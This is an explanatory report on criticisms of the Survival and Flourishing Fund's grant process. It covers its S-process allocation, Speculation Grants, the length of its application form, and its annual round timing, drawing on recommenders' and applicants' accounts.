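# Criticisms of the Survival and Flourishing Fund: feedback, timing, application burden and recommender conflicts

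## What the Survival and Flourishing Fund does and who has criticised it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises the evaluation of grant applications for wealthy donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. Most of the money goes to organisations working on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, with smaller sums for biosecurity, forecasting, longevity research and other causes. In each round, SFF invites outside evaluators to rate the applicants, uses an algorithm to turn the ratings into proposed grants, and publishes the result. Applicants, observers and some of the evaluators have criticised this process.

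### The organisations and the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a website that organises materials for donations, and states that it is "not a grantmaking entity". It recommends grants and others pay them, so there is no fund despite the name. An older SFF call for applications, *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, used the phrase "virtual fund". Any reporting requirements therefore come from whichever entity pays the grant, and SFF generally does not track what grantees do afterwards.

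Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) runs SFF's process and maintains the evaluation software. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and it names Tallinn as its primary client. SFC also pays out grants to for-profit companies. Charities receive their money by other routes, sometimes through a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor directs gifts to charities. A complaint about "SFF" may therefore concern SFC's staff, the invited evaluators or Tallinn, who each control different things.

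SFF's funding has grown since its late 2019 round, which distributed $2.01 million according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommended grants, above the advance estimate of $10 to $20 million. The listed recommendations ranged from $15,950 for the Millennium Project to $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, in which the funder promises to match outside donations to a recipient up to a set amount, so recipients get that money only if other donors give. The rounds from 2019 to 2025 total roughly $146 million, including $9.62 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised in 2023.

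SFF planned to distribute $20 to $40 million in 2026. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* assigned $14 to $28 million to the main round and the rest to three separate theme rounds, one each for climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement.

### A round from application to announcement

Applicants start by filling out a form, which is open all year. Each round has a deadline (April 22 for the main round of 2026), and applications submitted after it are considered in the next round.

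Applicants who submit the form also request a Speculation Grant, a smaller, faster grant that SFF arranges outside the round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the people who approve these grants, called Speculators. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives their number as about 40 and their average budget as around $500,000. A Speculator's approval starts the funding process early and guarantees the application a place in the round. The guarantee has become the more important of the two, since over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant, according to SFF. An evaluator can admit an application without one, but SFF says this is rare.

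A Speculation Grant counts towards the later grant. If the amount recommended in the round is larger, the applicant receives the difference; if it is smaller, the applicant keeps the Speculation Grant but gets nothing more. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes an example of each. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, had a Speculation Grant of $55,000 and a recommendation of $639,000, so it was due another $584,000. A laboratory at the Australian National University had $480,000 in Speculation Grant funding and a recommendation of $32,000, so it kept the $480,000.

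Meanwhile SFF and the funder draw up a list of candidates and invite the evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders. New people join every round. SFF planned to have twelve recommenders in the main round of 2026, with six in the Main Track, three in a Freedom Track and three in a Fairness Track. A track is a panel with its own budget inside the main round, though recommenders in every track may fund any eligible application. Theme rounds have their own recommenders. SFF does not share recommenders' names by default. Six of the twelve agreed to be named in 2024, and nine of twelve in 2025.

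Recommenders first look over the applications and declare conflicts of interest. Those with a conflict are recused, so they cannot fund that applicant or take part in most discussion of it. Recommenders then skim all the applications, investigate some of them, and debate them in meetings and in writing. For each applicant they evaluate, they draw a marginal value function, a curve that shows how much good they think each further dollar would do. The curve may stay level or fall, but it may not rise. If a recommender thinks a small group could use $200,000 well but nothing beyond that, the curve reaches zero at $200,000.

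The S-process, short for "simulation process", converts these curves into proposed grants. The software gives each recommender a simulated budget. It then allocates money from each budget in turn, each time to the applicant where that recommender would most value the next dollar, given what the applicant has already received from everyone.

Suppose that Anna and Ben have $200,000 each. Anna prefers to fund applicant X until it has $100,000, and then Y. Ben prefers to fund X until it has $150,000, and then Z. They split X's first $100,000 equally. Anna then gives her remaining $150,000 to Y, while Ben gives another $50,000 to X and his last $100,000 to Z. X and Y end up with $150,000 each, and Z gets $100,000 even if Anna thinks it is worthless.

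SFF intends this last feature. In its 2024 announcement, it explained that the system favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that every recommender finds acceptable, and warned readers not to treat the grants as the panel's average opinion. Since 2024, however, the software has included a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves average everybody else's. It accounted for $3.58 million of the 2025 recommendations.

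Each recommender's budget depends on Tallinn. He also draws curves, his own showing how much he values deferring to each recommender, and he adjusts them during the round. The effect can be large. In 2025, SFF expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each, but the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million and the three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million.

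Tallinn can make final adjustments to the amounts, and he can also make grants that the S-process did not endorse. SFF then publishes a table of recipients, amounts and purposes, with an asterisk next to any grant that a recommender wanted to publicly disown. After the 2025 round, it also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list for other donors of recommendations beyond the level that Tallinn had funded. A round takes around six to eight months from the opening announcement to the published recommendations.

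### The complaints and the witnesses

Critics make four main complaints. They say SFF explains its decisions too little, above all to applicants it turns down, and that its rounds are too infrequent and take too long. They also say it demands too much of applicants, both in the application form and in the conditions for getting into a round, and that it lets recommenders judge organisations run by people they know.

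The most detailed recent criticism is Zach Stein-Perlman's *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), published during the 2026 round. Stein-Perlman was one of that round's six Main Track recommenders, and it was his first round in the role. He calls the experience bad for both applicants and recommenders, but the post is less harsh than its title. He rates the funding decisions "moderately good" and guesses that they achieve over half the value a better system could get from the same budget. He also believes SFF is substantially net positive, setting aside the possibility that it crowds out similar efforts. He complains that SFF has left many easy improvements unmade. He acknowledges that his estimate of grant quality is rough, because the funders had not yet decided the 2026 grants and he was relying on past rounds, guesses about the current one and general reasoning about the process.

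Another recommender from the same round endorsed all of Stein-Perlman's post in a comment. The head of SFC, whom the post names only as Ethan, replied, correcting several factual claims, conceding that the software often falls short and defending some of the choices that Stein-Perlman had criticised. Ethan's reply is the fullest response from SFF's side to the 2026 criticisms. It is useful partly because SFC has records that no recommender has, such as the log of every edit in the evaluation software.

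Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, has seen more of SFF than the other critics. He published a long account of his first round as a recommender in 2021 and served again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, his report on the 2026 round, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Stein-Perlman's specific criticisms valid and describes a process under heavy strain, but he still views SFF positively overall. Because his two accounts are five years apart, readers can use them to distinguish some lasting features of the process from one year's problems.

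Applicants have mostly given their views in forum comments, and they disagree. Under Stein-Perlman's post, one commenter who knew SFF from the grantee's side admired its results but agreed that it was slow and awkward to deal with. Another was used to US National Institutes of Health applications, which can exceed 100 pages, and had found SFF's form much easier, though it contained many near-duplicate questions.

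This evidence is thin for some purposes but quite good on matters recommenders know at first hand, such as how many hours they worked, what the software did to their notes and what the meetings were like. Where Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz agree on such things, and Ethan does not dispute them, there is little reason to doubt them. Even so, first-hand witnesses make mistakes. Stein-Perlman reported that an AI had generated the confusing short names the software gave applications, but according to Ethan, people had assigned them by hand.

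Recommenders are in a much worse position to describe what happens to applicants. Stein-Perlman's claim that the length of the form keeps promising projects from applying is plausible, but a recommender never sees the projects that didn't apply. Rejected applicants could say more about several of the complaints than anyone else, but they rarely write about SFF in public, and many have a reason not to because they will want to apply to the same donor again. Successful applicants have less to complain about and may also not want to annoy a funder, so the public comments could overstate or understate the problems.

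Ethan put the 2026 pool at about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 in 2025. A recommender who served only in 2026 saw the process when it was most crowded, and some of what Stein-Perlman describes may result from that growth.

Some of these sources also have a stake in how SFF is judged. Ethan was defending his own organisation. Stein-Perlman hoped that SFF's funders would move to a new platform, Lightcone Commons, if it proved better. Mowshowitz wrote his 2026 report in a post promoting that platform, and had agreed to work for it as an evaluator. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct. None of this makes their reports false, and Mowshowitz, who had the clearest reason to criticise SFF, was the more favourable of the two critics.

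The published criticism is probably also incomplete. The recommender who endorsed Stein-Perlman's post was withholding an account of the issue that worried them most, because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled a policy on the matter in September. However, SFF's rules let recommenders publish their own ratings if they protect the anonymity of colleagues who want it and the privacy of applicants. One commenter could not recall a grantmaker at any other foundation writing publicly about why the foundation was doing a poor job. The amount of criticism is therefore a poor guide to whether SFF is worse than funders whose evaluators don't comment publicly.

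A survey would help show how widely recommenders share these views. Stein-Perlman predicted that at least three of the other five 2026 Main Track recommenders would report a negative experience overall if SFF asked them, though he expected most to be less pessimistic than he was. Ethan replied that SFC would collect feedback from recommenders and interview users as the round ended.

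## The application form and the test of eligibility

Before recommenders evaluate an organisation, it normally has to complete a long Google Form and win a Speculation Grant. Critics object to both requirements.

### What applicants have to produce

Several of SFF's old application forms are still online, and they show that the form has grown. The *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020) had 46 fields, 31 of them compulsory. The *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2* (2021) had 48, because SFF had replaced a yes-or-no question about partial funding with fields for a minimum grant, a maximum grant and comments. The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, the last form for charities before the current one, had 59 fields, 40 of them compulsory. The additions included four questions about the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, three more acknowledgements to tick and a question about recent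 large grants.

The count of 59 fields exaggerates the work, though, because nine were boxes to tick for acknowledgements and permissions and another six were for optional web links and their descriptions. The attachments took more effort. Charities had to supply a long-form document about their history and plans, an organisation chart, an anonymised list of staff pay, a budget of no more than a page and proof of charitable status. SFF warned them that they might need several sittings. All three forms linked to the same template for the long-form document, and previous applicants could update their old copy, which left them with less to do than newcomers.

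Much of the form was about money. On the 59-field version, applicants gave a base amount, the smallest grant worth considering and, if they wished, a maximum and a larger "ambitious" amount with its own budget. They said what they would do with roughly half the base amount and how confident they were in their spending plan. They also listed the funds they had, the funders they were approaching, recent large grants, funders who had turned them down and, optionally, past supporters who had stopped giving.

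Some of these questions could easily seem repetitive to an applicant. The commenter who preferred SFF's form to those of the US National Institutes of Health still complained about near-duplicates. But some of the repetition has a purpose. To draw their curves, recommenders need to know what an organisation would do with $100,000 as well as with $1 million. The minimum also affects the allocation directly. If the process assigns $5,000 to an applicant whose minimum is $10,000, the money goes to other applicants.

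SFF has since moved charities and companies to a single form, the SFF Funding Rolling Application. Applicants still attach a long-form document, with one template for charities and another for companies. In 2025 SFF added an optional part for matching pledges. Stein-Perlman says applicants can't really predict the implications of opting in.

Applicants to a theme round also fill in a supplement. SFF's *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* has nine fields, four of which only identify the applicant. In the other five, the applicant explains how the project fits the theme, which human capacity it would enhance, what it should achieve within a year, what the organisation has done before and how it has considered fair distribution. This adds little to the main form, but an organisation that wants to enter several rounds has more to do, because SFF requires a separate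 application for each, with a different team, plan and budget.

Prospective applicants can read a winning application from The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research. The Unjournal published it verbatim as *Survival and Flourishing Fund (successful)*, with the long-form document under its own heading.

Meeting the legal requirements can be harder than answering the questions. A non-profit project needs charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers money on the project's behalf. Independent researchers must have an agreement with a sponsor before they apply. Companies must already be incorporated and have a company bank account.

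Clark (2026), in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, describes encountering these rules for the first time. (EA is effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety funding.) Clark, who runs a small AI safety project in Michigan, formed a company to apply, and an online bank then refused it an account. Clark also wasted hours completing the charity template before discovering that companies had a different one. But Clark praised the link that lets applicants edit their answers after submission, and used it to rewrite a description that a recommender had found too abstract.

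### Whether the form is unusually long

Mowshowitz, writing as a recommender in 2021, called the burden of applying very low, mainly because the grants were large. Recommenders that year had more money than projects they wanted to fund, and he thought even a low-effort application was worth making. He was slightly less positive in his advice to the next round's applicants. He called the application "not bad", but said that it could be quicker and easier, and that he got stressed just thinking about someone else answering the open-ended requests for detail. He advised applicants to leave most of the detail out.

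Five years later, *SFF is very suboptimal* described the application as "exceptionally long and annoying" and an outlier among funders. The two judgements are compatible, since Mowshowitz compared the work of applying with the money an applicant might win, while Stein-Perlman compared it with other application forms.

Other funders in the field ask for less. Habryka (2023) estimated in *Launching Lightspeed Grants* that applications to that programme, which used a similar allocation process and had Tallinn as its main funder, would take one to two hours. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* estimates that the initial application for a 2026 call, offering mostly grants of $100,000 to $2 million, takes under an hour for anyone who already has a project idea. Habryka's new platform has only four required sections, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says that applying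 "takes a few minutes".

These are the funders' own estimates, and applicants probably take longer. Habryka observed in 2023 that nervous applicants often spend far more time than they need to. Astralis's estimate also covered only an initial application. Even so, a form that may need several sittings is long by the standards of AI safety funders, though short by those of the National Institutes of Health.

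None of these witnesses says how many hours SFF's form took to complete. SFF could find out by adding one question at the end of the form. Its older forms had an optional box for feedback on the process.

### Getting into the round

The forms for 2020 and 2021 did not require a Speculation Grant. *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, which introduced the programme to a wider audience, presented the grants as a way to get money quickly outside the rounds. Later, applicants also needed a Speculation Grant to enter a round. Mowshowitz says this preliminary evaluation is the only change to the core process since his first round.

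SFF gave Speculators until May 6, two weeks after the application deadline, to approve applications for the main round of 2026. An application approved after the cut-off goes into the following round.

SFF expects Speculators to weigh its mission, Tallinn's priorities and their own view of what makes a strong project. Speculators also have a reason to consider what recommenders will want, since SFF adjusts Speculators' budgets according to how their grants turn out. SFF's recent policies to limit funding for advocacy are another obstacle for some applicants.

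The other way for an application to be considered is what SFF calls "whitelisting". A recommender can whitelist an application only if it arrived before the deadline, and must then evaluate it, which adds to an already heavy workload.

After *Lightcone Commons* appeared, a commenter disputed Habryka's statement that SFF required a Speculation Grant, pointing out that recommenders could let applications in without one. Habryka welcomed this as an apparently recent change, noting that SFF's 2025 guidance had been stricter, and softened his wording. But he said he would not feel comfortable telling anyone that the grants were "optional in any meaningful way". That seems right from the applicant's side, because an applicant can request a Speculation Grant but has no comparable way to request whitelisting by a recommender, and may not know who the recommenders are.

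### What the 95% figure means

Applicants can easily take SFF's 95% figure as encouragement. Clark took it to mean that Speculators approve over 95% of applicants, and concluded that hardly any selection happens at this stage.

The figure cannot support that conclusion, because SFF counts only applications that reached evaluation, and nearly all of those got there through a Speculation Grant. Suppose recommenders evaluate 200 applications, of which 192 have Speculation Grants and eight came in through whitelisting. The share with a grant would be 96% whether 240 organisations applied and Speculators approved 80% of them, or 1,000 applied and Speculators approved about 19%.

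Calculating the real pass rate requires the number of applications submitted, which SFF's 2026 announcement does not give. Mowshowitz reports that over 200 applications remained in 2026 after the filter had removed those without an initial endorsement. The filter therefore removed some, but the number can't be calculated from his figure. The 95% figure is not evidence that SFF loses many good projects because they never hear of it, though Clark may still be right about that.

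The chance of reaching the recommenders matters to any organisation deciding whether to apply. An organisation may spend a week on the form if it believes the chance is 95%, but might not if it thinks the chance is only 20%. SFF could make this chance clearer by publishing both the number of applications submitted and the number evaluated.

### Whether there is a second application

Stein-Perlman complained that applicants must now submit another application explaining why they need money quickly, even if they don't. Ethan replied that the request is part of the same Google Form and applicants may leave the question about urgency blank.

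Ethan is right about 2026. Stein-Perlman's description fits the retired charity form, which required applicants to submit a separate Speculation Grant Application after completing it and to tick a box acknowledging this requirement. SFF has therefore fixed part of the problem.

Applicants still need to persuade both Speculators, who decide whether to commit money now, and recommenders, who decide how to divide a budget months later. An applicant with no urgent need may worry that a Speculator will hold a blank answer against it. SFF says a blank answer is acceptable, but checking whether the worry is justified would require approval rates for applications with and without an answer.

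### What a shorter form would do

Ethan defends the length of the form as a filter. He argues that if SFF made it shorter and simpler, more people would send low-effort applications, which would compete for attention with the careful ones. He adds that SFC is looking for ways to improve the experience for applicants while reducing the number of low-effort applications.

A shorter application form could reduce the total time applicants spend but increase the time Speculators spend reading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the long form takes 20 hours to complete and attracts 200 applicants, and that Speculators spend 15 minutes reading each application. Applicants spend 4,000 hours in total and Speculators spend 50. If SFF cut the form to four hours' work and the number of applicants rose to 500, applicants would spend 2,000 hours and Speculators 125.

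The change saves applicants 2,000 hours and adds 75 hours of reading for Speculators. Judged on hours alone, the long form is better only if a Speculator's hour is worth more than about 27 applicant hours. The sound part of Ethan's argument is that Speculators may not have the extra 75 hours. If they can spare only 50 hours in total, they will have six minutes for each application instead of 15, and they will make more mistakes.

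The argument also depends on who drops out when the form is long. An applicant has reason to apply if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the grant exceeds the cost of applying. If an applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, a 20-hour form costs $1,000. Applying for $200,000 is then worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%, so the form will hardly discourage a weak project that requests a large grant. Applying for $16,000, about the size of the smallest grant recommended in 2025, requires a chance above 6.25%. A long form therefore screens out small requests more effectively than bad ones. It is also harder on people with no fundraising staff or no old application to update.

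Real applicants don't calculate like this, and a tedious form probably does put off some people who would otherwise send in a careless idea. It's uncertain how many, and AI has weakened the filter by making it easy to fill a long form with plausible text. Lightcone Commons attaches a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, to each application, so its staff evidently expect some applicants to do this.

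The available evidence is inconclusive. Lightspeed's 2023 round, with its one-to-two-hour form, received about 600 requests, while SFF's 2025 round had about 120 proposals. This comparison is only weak support for Ethan's view, because Lightspeed was open to individuals and to projects without a charitable sponsor, and SFF's 120 were what remained after Speculators had made their choices. SFF's own pool also grew to about 200 in 2026 despite the long form.

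Long applications also take up recommenders' attention. Stein-Perlman thinks he read no application in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. If an applicant carefully writes ten pages and the reader sees one paragraph, much of that work is wasted. The other pages may still be useful when a recommender investigates a project closely, but that is a reason to request them only from those projects.

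The total burden of applying is modest compared with the money SFF distributes. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a fellowship that pays for one year of research and draws 300 applicants, who each spend a day applying and together use more research time than the fellowship provides. SFF is far from that point. The 4,000 hours in the invented example come to about two working years, or $200,000 at $50 an hour, which is 1% of a $20 million round. The possible loss of good projects is a more serious objection to the form than the hours it takes, but it is much harder to measure.

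### Asking for less at first

SFF could ask for a short application first and require the full form only from projects that pass. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. It received over 800 short applications and invited 101 applicants to submit full ones, so about 700 didn't have to.

To extend the invented example, suppose that 500 organisations each spend one hour on a first-stage pitch, and Speculators read each pitch in four minutes. The Speculators then invite 80 of the organisations to complete the 20-hour form, and spend 15 minutes on each completed form.

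| Design | Applicants | Applicants' hours | Speculators' hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long form for everyone | 200 | 4,000 | 50 |
| Four-hour form for everyone | 500 | 2,000 | 125 |
| One-hour form, then long form for 80 | 500 | 2,100 | 53 |

The two-stage version needs about as much reading as the long form but takes about half as much of the applicants' time. This result depends on the invented numbers. If 1,000 organisations sent in the one-hour form, applicants would spend 2,600 hours and Speculators about 87. Applicants would still save a lot of time, but SFF would need more reading time.

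SFF already selects applicants in two stages, first by Speculators and then by recommenders, but it collects the full application before either stage. If it requested the long-form document, the organisation chart and the pay list only after a Speculator's approval, applicants whom Speculators turn down would not have to prepare them.

There are practical objections. Speculators gave out over $8 million in April and May 2026, according to Ethan, and they may want more than a one-page pitch before funding people, especially people they have never heard of. SFF also needs legal and tax details early to pay grants quickly. The two weeks between the main deadline and the Speculators' cut-off would leave late applicants little time to complete a second form.

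SFF could avoid most of this by letting Speculators admit a project to the round without paying it anything yet. Applicants who needed money immediately would supply the full details up front, and the others could do so after admission. Because the form is open all year, organisations that applied early would have plenty of time, though SFF would probably need an earlier deadline for the short stage.

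Lightcone Commons dropped the Speculation Grant requirement. Its staff read every application on arrival and give it an initial rating of one to five stars, and evaluators can then choose what to read. This moves the work of sorting from applicants to staff, whom the platform can pay out of its 3% fee. One commenter asked whether the staff's own criteria would end up directing the money, a question that applies equally to SFF's Speculators. Lightcone Commons has since announced in *The commons without the tragedy* that the first round's grants are decided. If both organisations published how many applications they received and what share they considered worth funding, readers could check whether the shorter form had brought in more good projects or mainly more applications to read.

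## How often rounds run and how long the money takes

An organisation that has completed the form and won a Speculator's approval still has to wait for the round. SFF now runs its main round once a year, and critics object to both the gap between rounds and the months each one takes. SFF replies that Speculation Grants get money to applicants sooner.

### From two rounds a year to one

SFF ran two rounds a year from 2020 to 2023 and has run one main round a year since 2024, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. A smaller round in 2024 distributed another $4.1 million, but only for work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a proposed type of security mechanism for AI chips.

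An organisation could apply for Tallinn's money three times in 2023, but usually only once in 2024. One of the 2023 chances was Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn also funded. It ran at the same time as SFF's round in the second half of the year, with separate recommenders and a similar pool of applicants (SFF, 2023).

SFF lists the rounds but doesn't say why it dropped the second one. It may have merged two panels into one, since six recommenders served in the second half of 2023 and twelve in the main round of 2024. That is a guess, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, new in 2024, also needed their own recommenders.

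SFF added rounds again in 2026, partly to support work that earlier rounds had seldom funded. The recommenders in these three theme rounds consider only applications on their theme, so an organisation that studies, say, how to detect deception by AI models still has one deadline a year.

### The 2026 calendar

SFF published these dates for 2026. The last column is the time from the deadline to the latest date by which SFF expected to pay.

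| Round | Deadline | Recommendations expected | Payment expected by | Longest expected wait for money |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Main | April 22 | September | End of 2026 | 8 months |
| Climate change | June 10 | End of November | End of March 2027 | Almost 10 months |
| Animal welfare | June 24 | End of November | End of March 2027 | 9 months |
| Human self-enhancement | July 8 | End of November | End of March 2027 | Almost 9 months |

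SFF warned that the dates could change. They are forecasts, not a record of when the money arrived.

Some applicants could wait longer than the table shows. A Speculator can move an application from the main round to a theme round if it seems to have a better chance there. An organisation that applied by April 22 and ended up in a theme round might wait seven months for a decision and eleven months for the money.

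Applicants who just miss the deadline wait the longest. If an organisation applied to the main round on April 23, 2026, one day late, SFF would hold the application for the next round. If the 2027 round keeps the same dates, the organisation would get its decision in September 2027, about 17 months after applying, and might not have the money until the end of December, after 20 months. Had it applied a day earlier, it would have waited about five months for the decision and eight for the money. Late applicants can still receive Speculation Grants in the meantime.

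Many organisations discover that they need money months before the next deadline. If such needs arise evenly through the year, the average organisation waits 11 months, six for the next deadline and five for a decision. The longest wait is 17 months, though few organisations miss a deadline narrowly enough to face it. Two evenly spaced rounds a year would cut the average wait to eight months and the longest to 11, even if SFF took as long as it does now to evaluate each application.

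### What the wait costs applicants

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman says SFF is slow, taking five months from deadline to decision. This fits SFF's own calendar, and Ethan did not dispute it.

A team member at Manifund, a charity that runs an online funding platform, gave the same figure for 2024, writing in a forum comment that Manifund had waited about five months for a decision. It had asked for up to $1.2 million and got $90,000, the amount in SFF's list for 2024. In earlier years the wait had been closer to two or three months. The commenter thought SFF was unusually slow in 2024 because it was changing its process, but the 2026 calendar suggests the slower pace has lasted.

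Manifund is also a funder and prides itself on moving money quickly, so its staff may mind delays more than most. An early grant is only a partial remedy for delays. SFF awarded Manifund $60,000 of the $90,000 as a Speculation Grant before the round ended, but for the rest of the round Manifund could not know whether it would get nothing more, another $30,000 or over a million dollars.

That uncertainty makes hiring difficult. The Manifund commenter argued that a grantee who hears a month earlier can often start hiring a month earlier. A careful organisation won't offer someone a year-long job based only on a pending application. Stein-Perlman similarly argues that many new projects need at least a year's money before they can start or expand.

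Applicants also can't easily estimate their chances while they wait. According to Stein-Perlman, even recommenders have little idea how much each applicant will receive, because the total budget and its division among recommenders aren't settled until the very end. In 2025 the total far exceeded SFF's advance estimate, but grantees found out too late for it to help them plan the year.

The wait also uses up an applicant's runway, the time it can keep operating on the money it already has. An organisation with six months of runway on April 22 runs out of money in late October. The decision should arrive before then, but the payment might not come until the end of December. To be safe, the organisation needs more than eight months' money on the day of the deadline, and many small projects apply because they don't have that much. Stein-Perlman believes recommenders pay too little attention to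 runway, partly because the software doesn't make it prominent.

Plans can also go out of date before the money arrives. An applicant's budget may be eight months old by the time a main-round grant is paid, and in AI safety, another group could finish the same research or a relevant bill could fail in that time. Applicants can edit their answers while they wait, but a recommender who has already read the application may not notice the change.

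A slow process favours applicants who already have money over those who need it to start. An established organisation with 18 months of reserves can plan around an annual round, especially if it has applied before.

### Speculation Grants as fast money

SFF started Speculation Grants in early 2022. That January, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute to charities as he saw fit. Aaronson was one of about 20 volunteer Speculators, whose combined budget was about $4 million according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. SFF later gave a figure of about $10 million for a group of the same size. By February 2025, about 40 Speculators had about $20 million between them.

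The grants are quick because only one Speculator needs to approve an application, but that Speculator has to notice it among many others. Early grants included $250,000 for the organisation Silent Cry, $100,000 for a university cybersecurity lab and several much smaller sums for mathematics education. SFF cautioned that individuals had chosen these grants and that they might not fit the fund's long-term vision.

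A Speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, and SFF says that most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month. It also says that charities typically receive the money about 20 business days after approval, so the whole process takes around five weeks at best and two months in an ordinary case. However, checks by the donor-advised fund that pays the grant can add one to three months, and companies go through background checks that can take just as long. A charity could therefore wait five months for its money, with one month for approval, one for ordinary processing and three for checks, which is how long the main round takes to reach a decision.

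SFF sets no time limit for rejecting an application. It notifies unsuccessful applicants after the Speculators' cut-off for the round, which was May 6 for the main round in 2026. Someone who applied the previous October could have waited seven months to learn that no Speculator was interested.

SFF's published results show that it had already paid 21% of the money recommended in 2024 through Speculation Grants ($3.99 million of $19.01 million), and 18% in 2025 ($6.15 million of $34.33 million). Organisations had to wait until the end of the round, or longer, for about four-fifths of the money. Another $0.88 million of the 2025 recommendations was Speculation Grants awarded as matching pledges, so the recipients still had to raise money from other donors to claim it.

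The early money was also unevenly spread. SFF's results for 2025 include 82 recommended projects with Speculation Grants, and just over half of these grants were for $40,000 or less. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, was recommended $754,000 in total but had only $20,000 early, which was too little to expand on. A policy centre at the RAND Corporation had $490,000 early out of $1,022,000. The independent researcher John Wentworth had $200,000 out of $258,000, enough to get on with most of a year's plans before the round ended.

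Some of the small grants were probably not meant as urgent funding. In 2024, 21 of the recommended projects had Speculation Grants of exactly $10,000. One went to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and was later recommended for $522,000. Longview probably had no emergency that $10,000 would have solved. But a Speculation Grant guarantees a place in the round, so a Speculator can let an applicant in by granting a small amount.

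The programme appears to have grown in 2026. Ethan's figure for April and May alone, over $8 million, exceeds the $7.67 million in Speculation Grants on the whole 2025 list. If all of it went to applicants in the main round, it would equal 29% to 57% of that round's planned budget of $14 to $28 million, which would be a substantial answer to the complaint about speed. But the figure is for approvals, not payments, and some of the money may have gone to applicants in the theme rounds or to projects that recommenders later rejected.

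### How the deadline affects the fast route

SFF accepts requests for Speculation Grants all year, but the way it refills Speculators' budgets gives them a reason to approve requests shortly before the cut-off for a round.

When a Speculator approves a grant, SFF subtracts it from the Speculator's budget. After the next round has evaluated the grantee, SFF adds back an amount that depends on how valuable the grant turned out to be:

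new budget = old budget − grant + (assessed value × multiplier)

A grant's assessed value is the amount of money that would have done as much good if spent at the highest rate of value in the round. If the recommenders' curves imply that a $50,000 grant did as much good as $33,000 spent at that rate, its assessed value is $33,000. The multiplier is the total Tallinn sets aside for refilling budgets, divided by the combined assessed value of all the Speculation Grants.

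In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and approves a $50,000 grant, which leaves $150,000. The grant's assessed value is $33,000 and the multiplier is 3, so Alice gets $99,000 back and ends up with $249,000. With a multiplier of 1, she would have had $183,000. SFF calls this arrangement an "impact future", by analogy with a financial contract that pays out according to a later price.

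SFF moves any grant approved after the cut-off to the next round. If budgets are refilled when a round ends, a Speculator who approved a grant for the main round on May 6, 2026 could expect the refill around September 2026, but waiting one more day would delay the expected refill until around September 2027. A Speculator who wants to keep making grants therefore has a reason to approve them before the cut-off.

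When SFF held two rounds a year, this difference was only about six months. Dropping the second round made Speculation Grants more necessary and also gave Speculators a stronger reason to concentrate them in one part of the year.

SFF tells applicants that their chances of approval are generally best when a round is open, and it allows Speculators to wait until they have seen who else has applied. The $8 million that Ethan mentioned was approved in the two months around the main deadline. So the fast route may be slower for an organisation that loses a major donor in October than for one that needs money in April.

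The effect may be limited. If Speculators still had about $20 million in 2026, they had around $12 million left after approving $8 million, so they could have kept making grants for the rest of the year. SFF could show whether they did by publishing approvals by month. If approvals do nearly stop in the summer, SFF could reserve part of each budget for grants made after the cut-off.

### Why SFF evaluates in batches

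Deciding on everyone at once has an advantage, because a funder can compare all the applicants before committing any money. Suppose a funder has $200,000 and three projects request $100,000 each. The projects apply in January, May and September, and would do 5, 7 and 9 points of good. A funder who waits until September picks the best two and gets 16 points. One who funds each acceptable project as it arrives picks the first two and gets 12.

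The advantage shrinks if projects lose value while they wait. If the delay reduces the January project to 3 points and the May project to 4, the batch yields 13. A funder that decides as applications arrive can also do better by setting a bar. With a bar of 6 points, it would turn down the January project, fund the other two on time and get 16 points. With a bar of 8, it would fund only the September project and leave half its money unspent.

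To set the right bar for funding, a funder has to know roughly what applications will arrive later and how much money it will have. SFF's past rounds are a good guide to future applicants, but its budget is harder to predict because Tallinn settles it at the end. If SFF accepted applications on a rolling basis, Tallinn would probably have to commit to a budget earlier.

Batches also help funders avoid paying for the same thing twice. In 2023, Lightspeed decided its grants first, and SFF took those amounts into account in its own round to avoid accidentally overfunding applicants to both.

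Some funders in the field decide on a rolling basis. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants for work on AI risk, switched from rounds to rolling applications in 2021, according to its grant report *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. The fund approved 18 grants that July, worth about $982,000. It had recently received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, so some of Tallinn's money was already reaching applicants through rolling applications.

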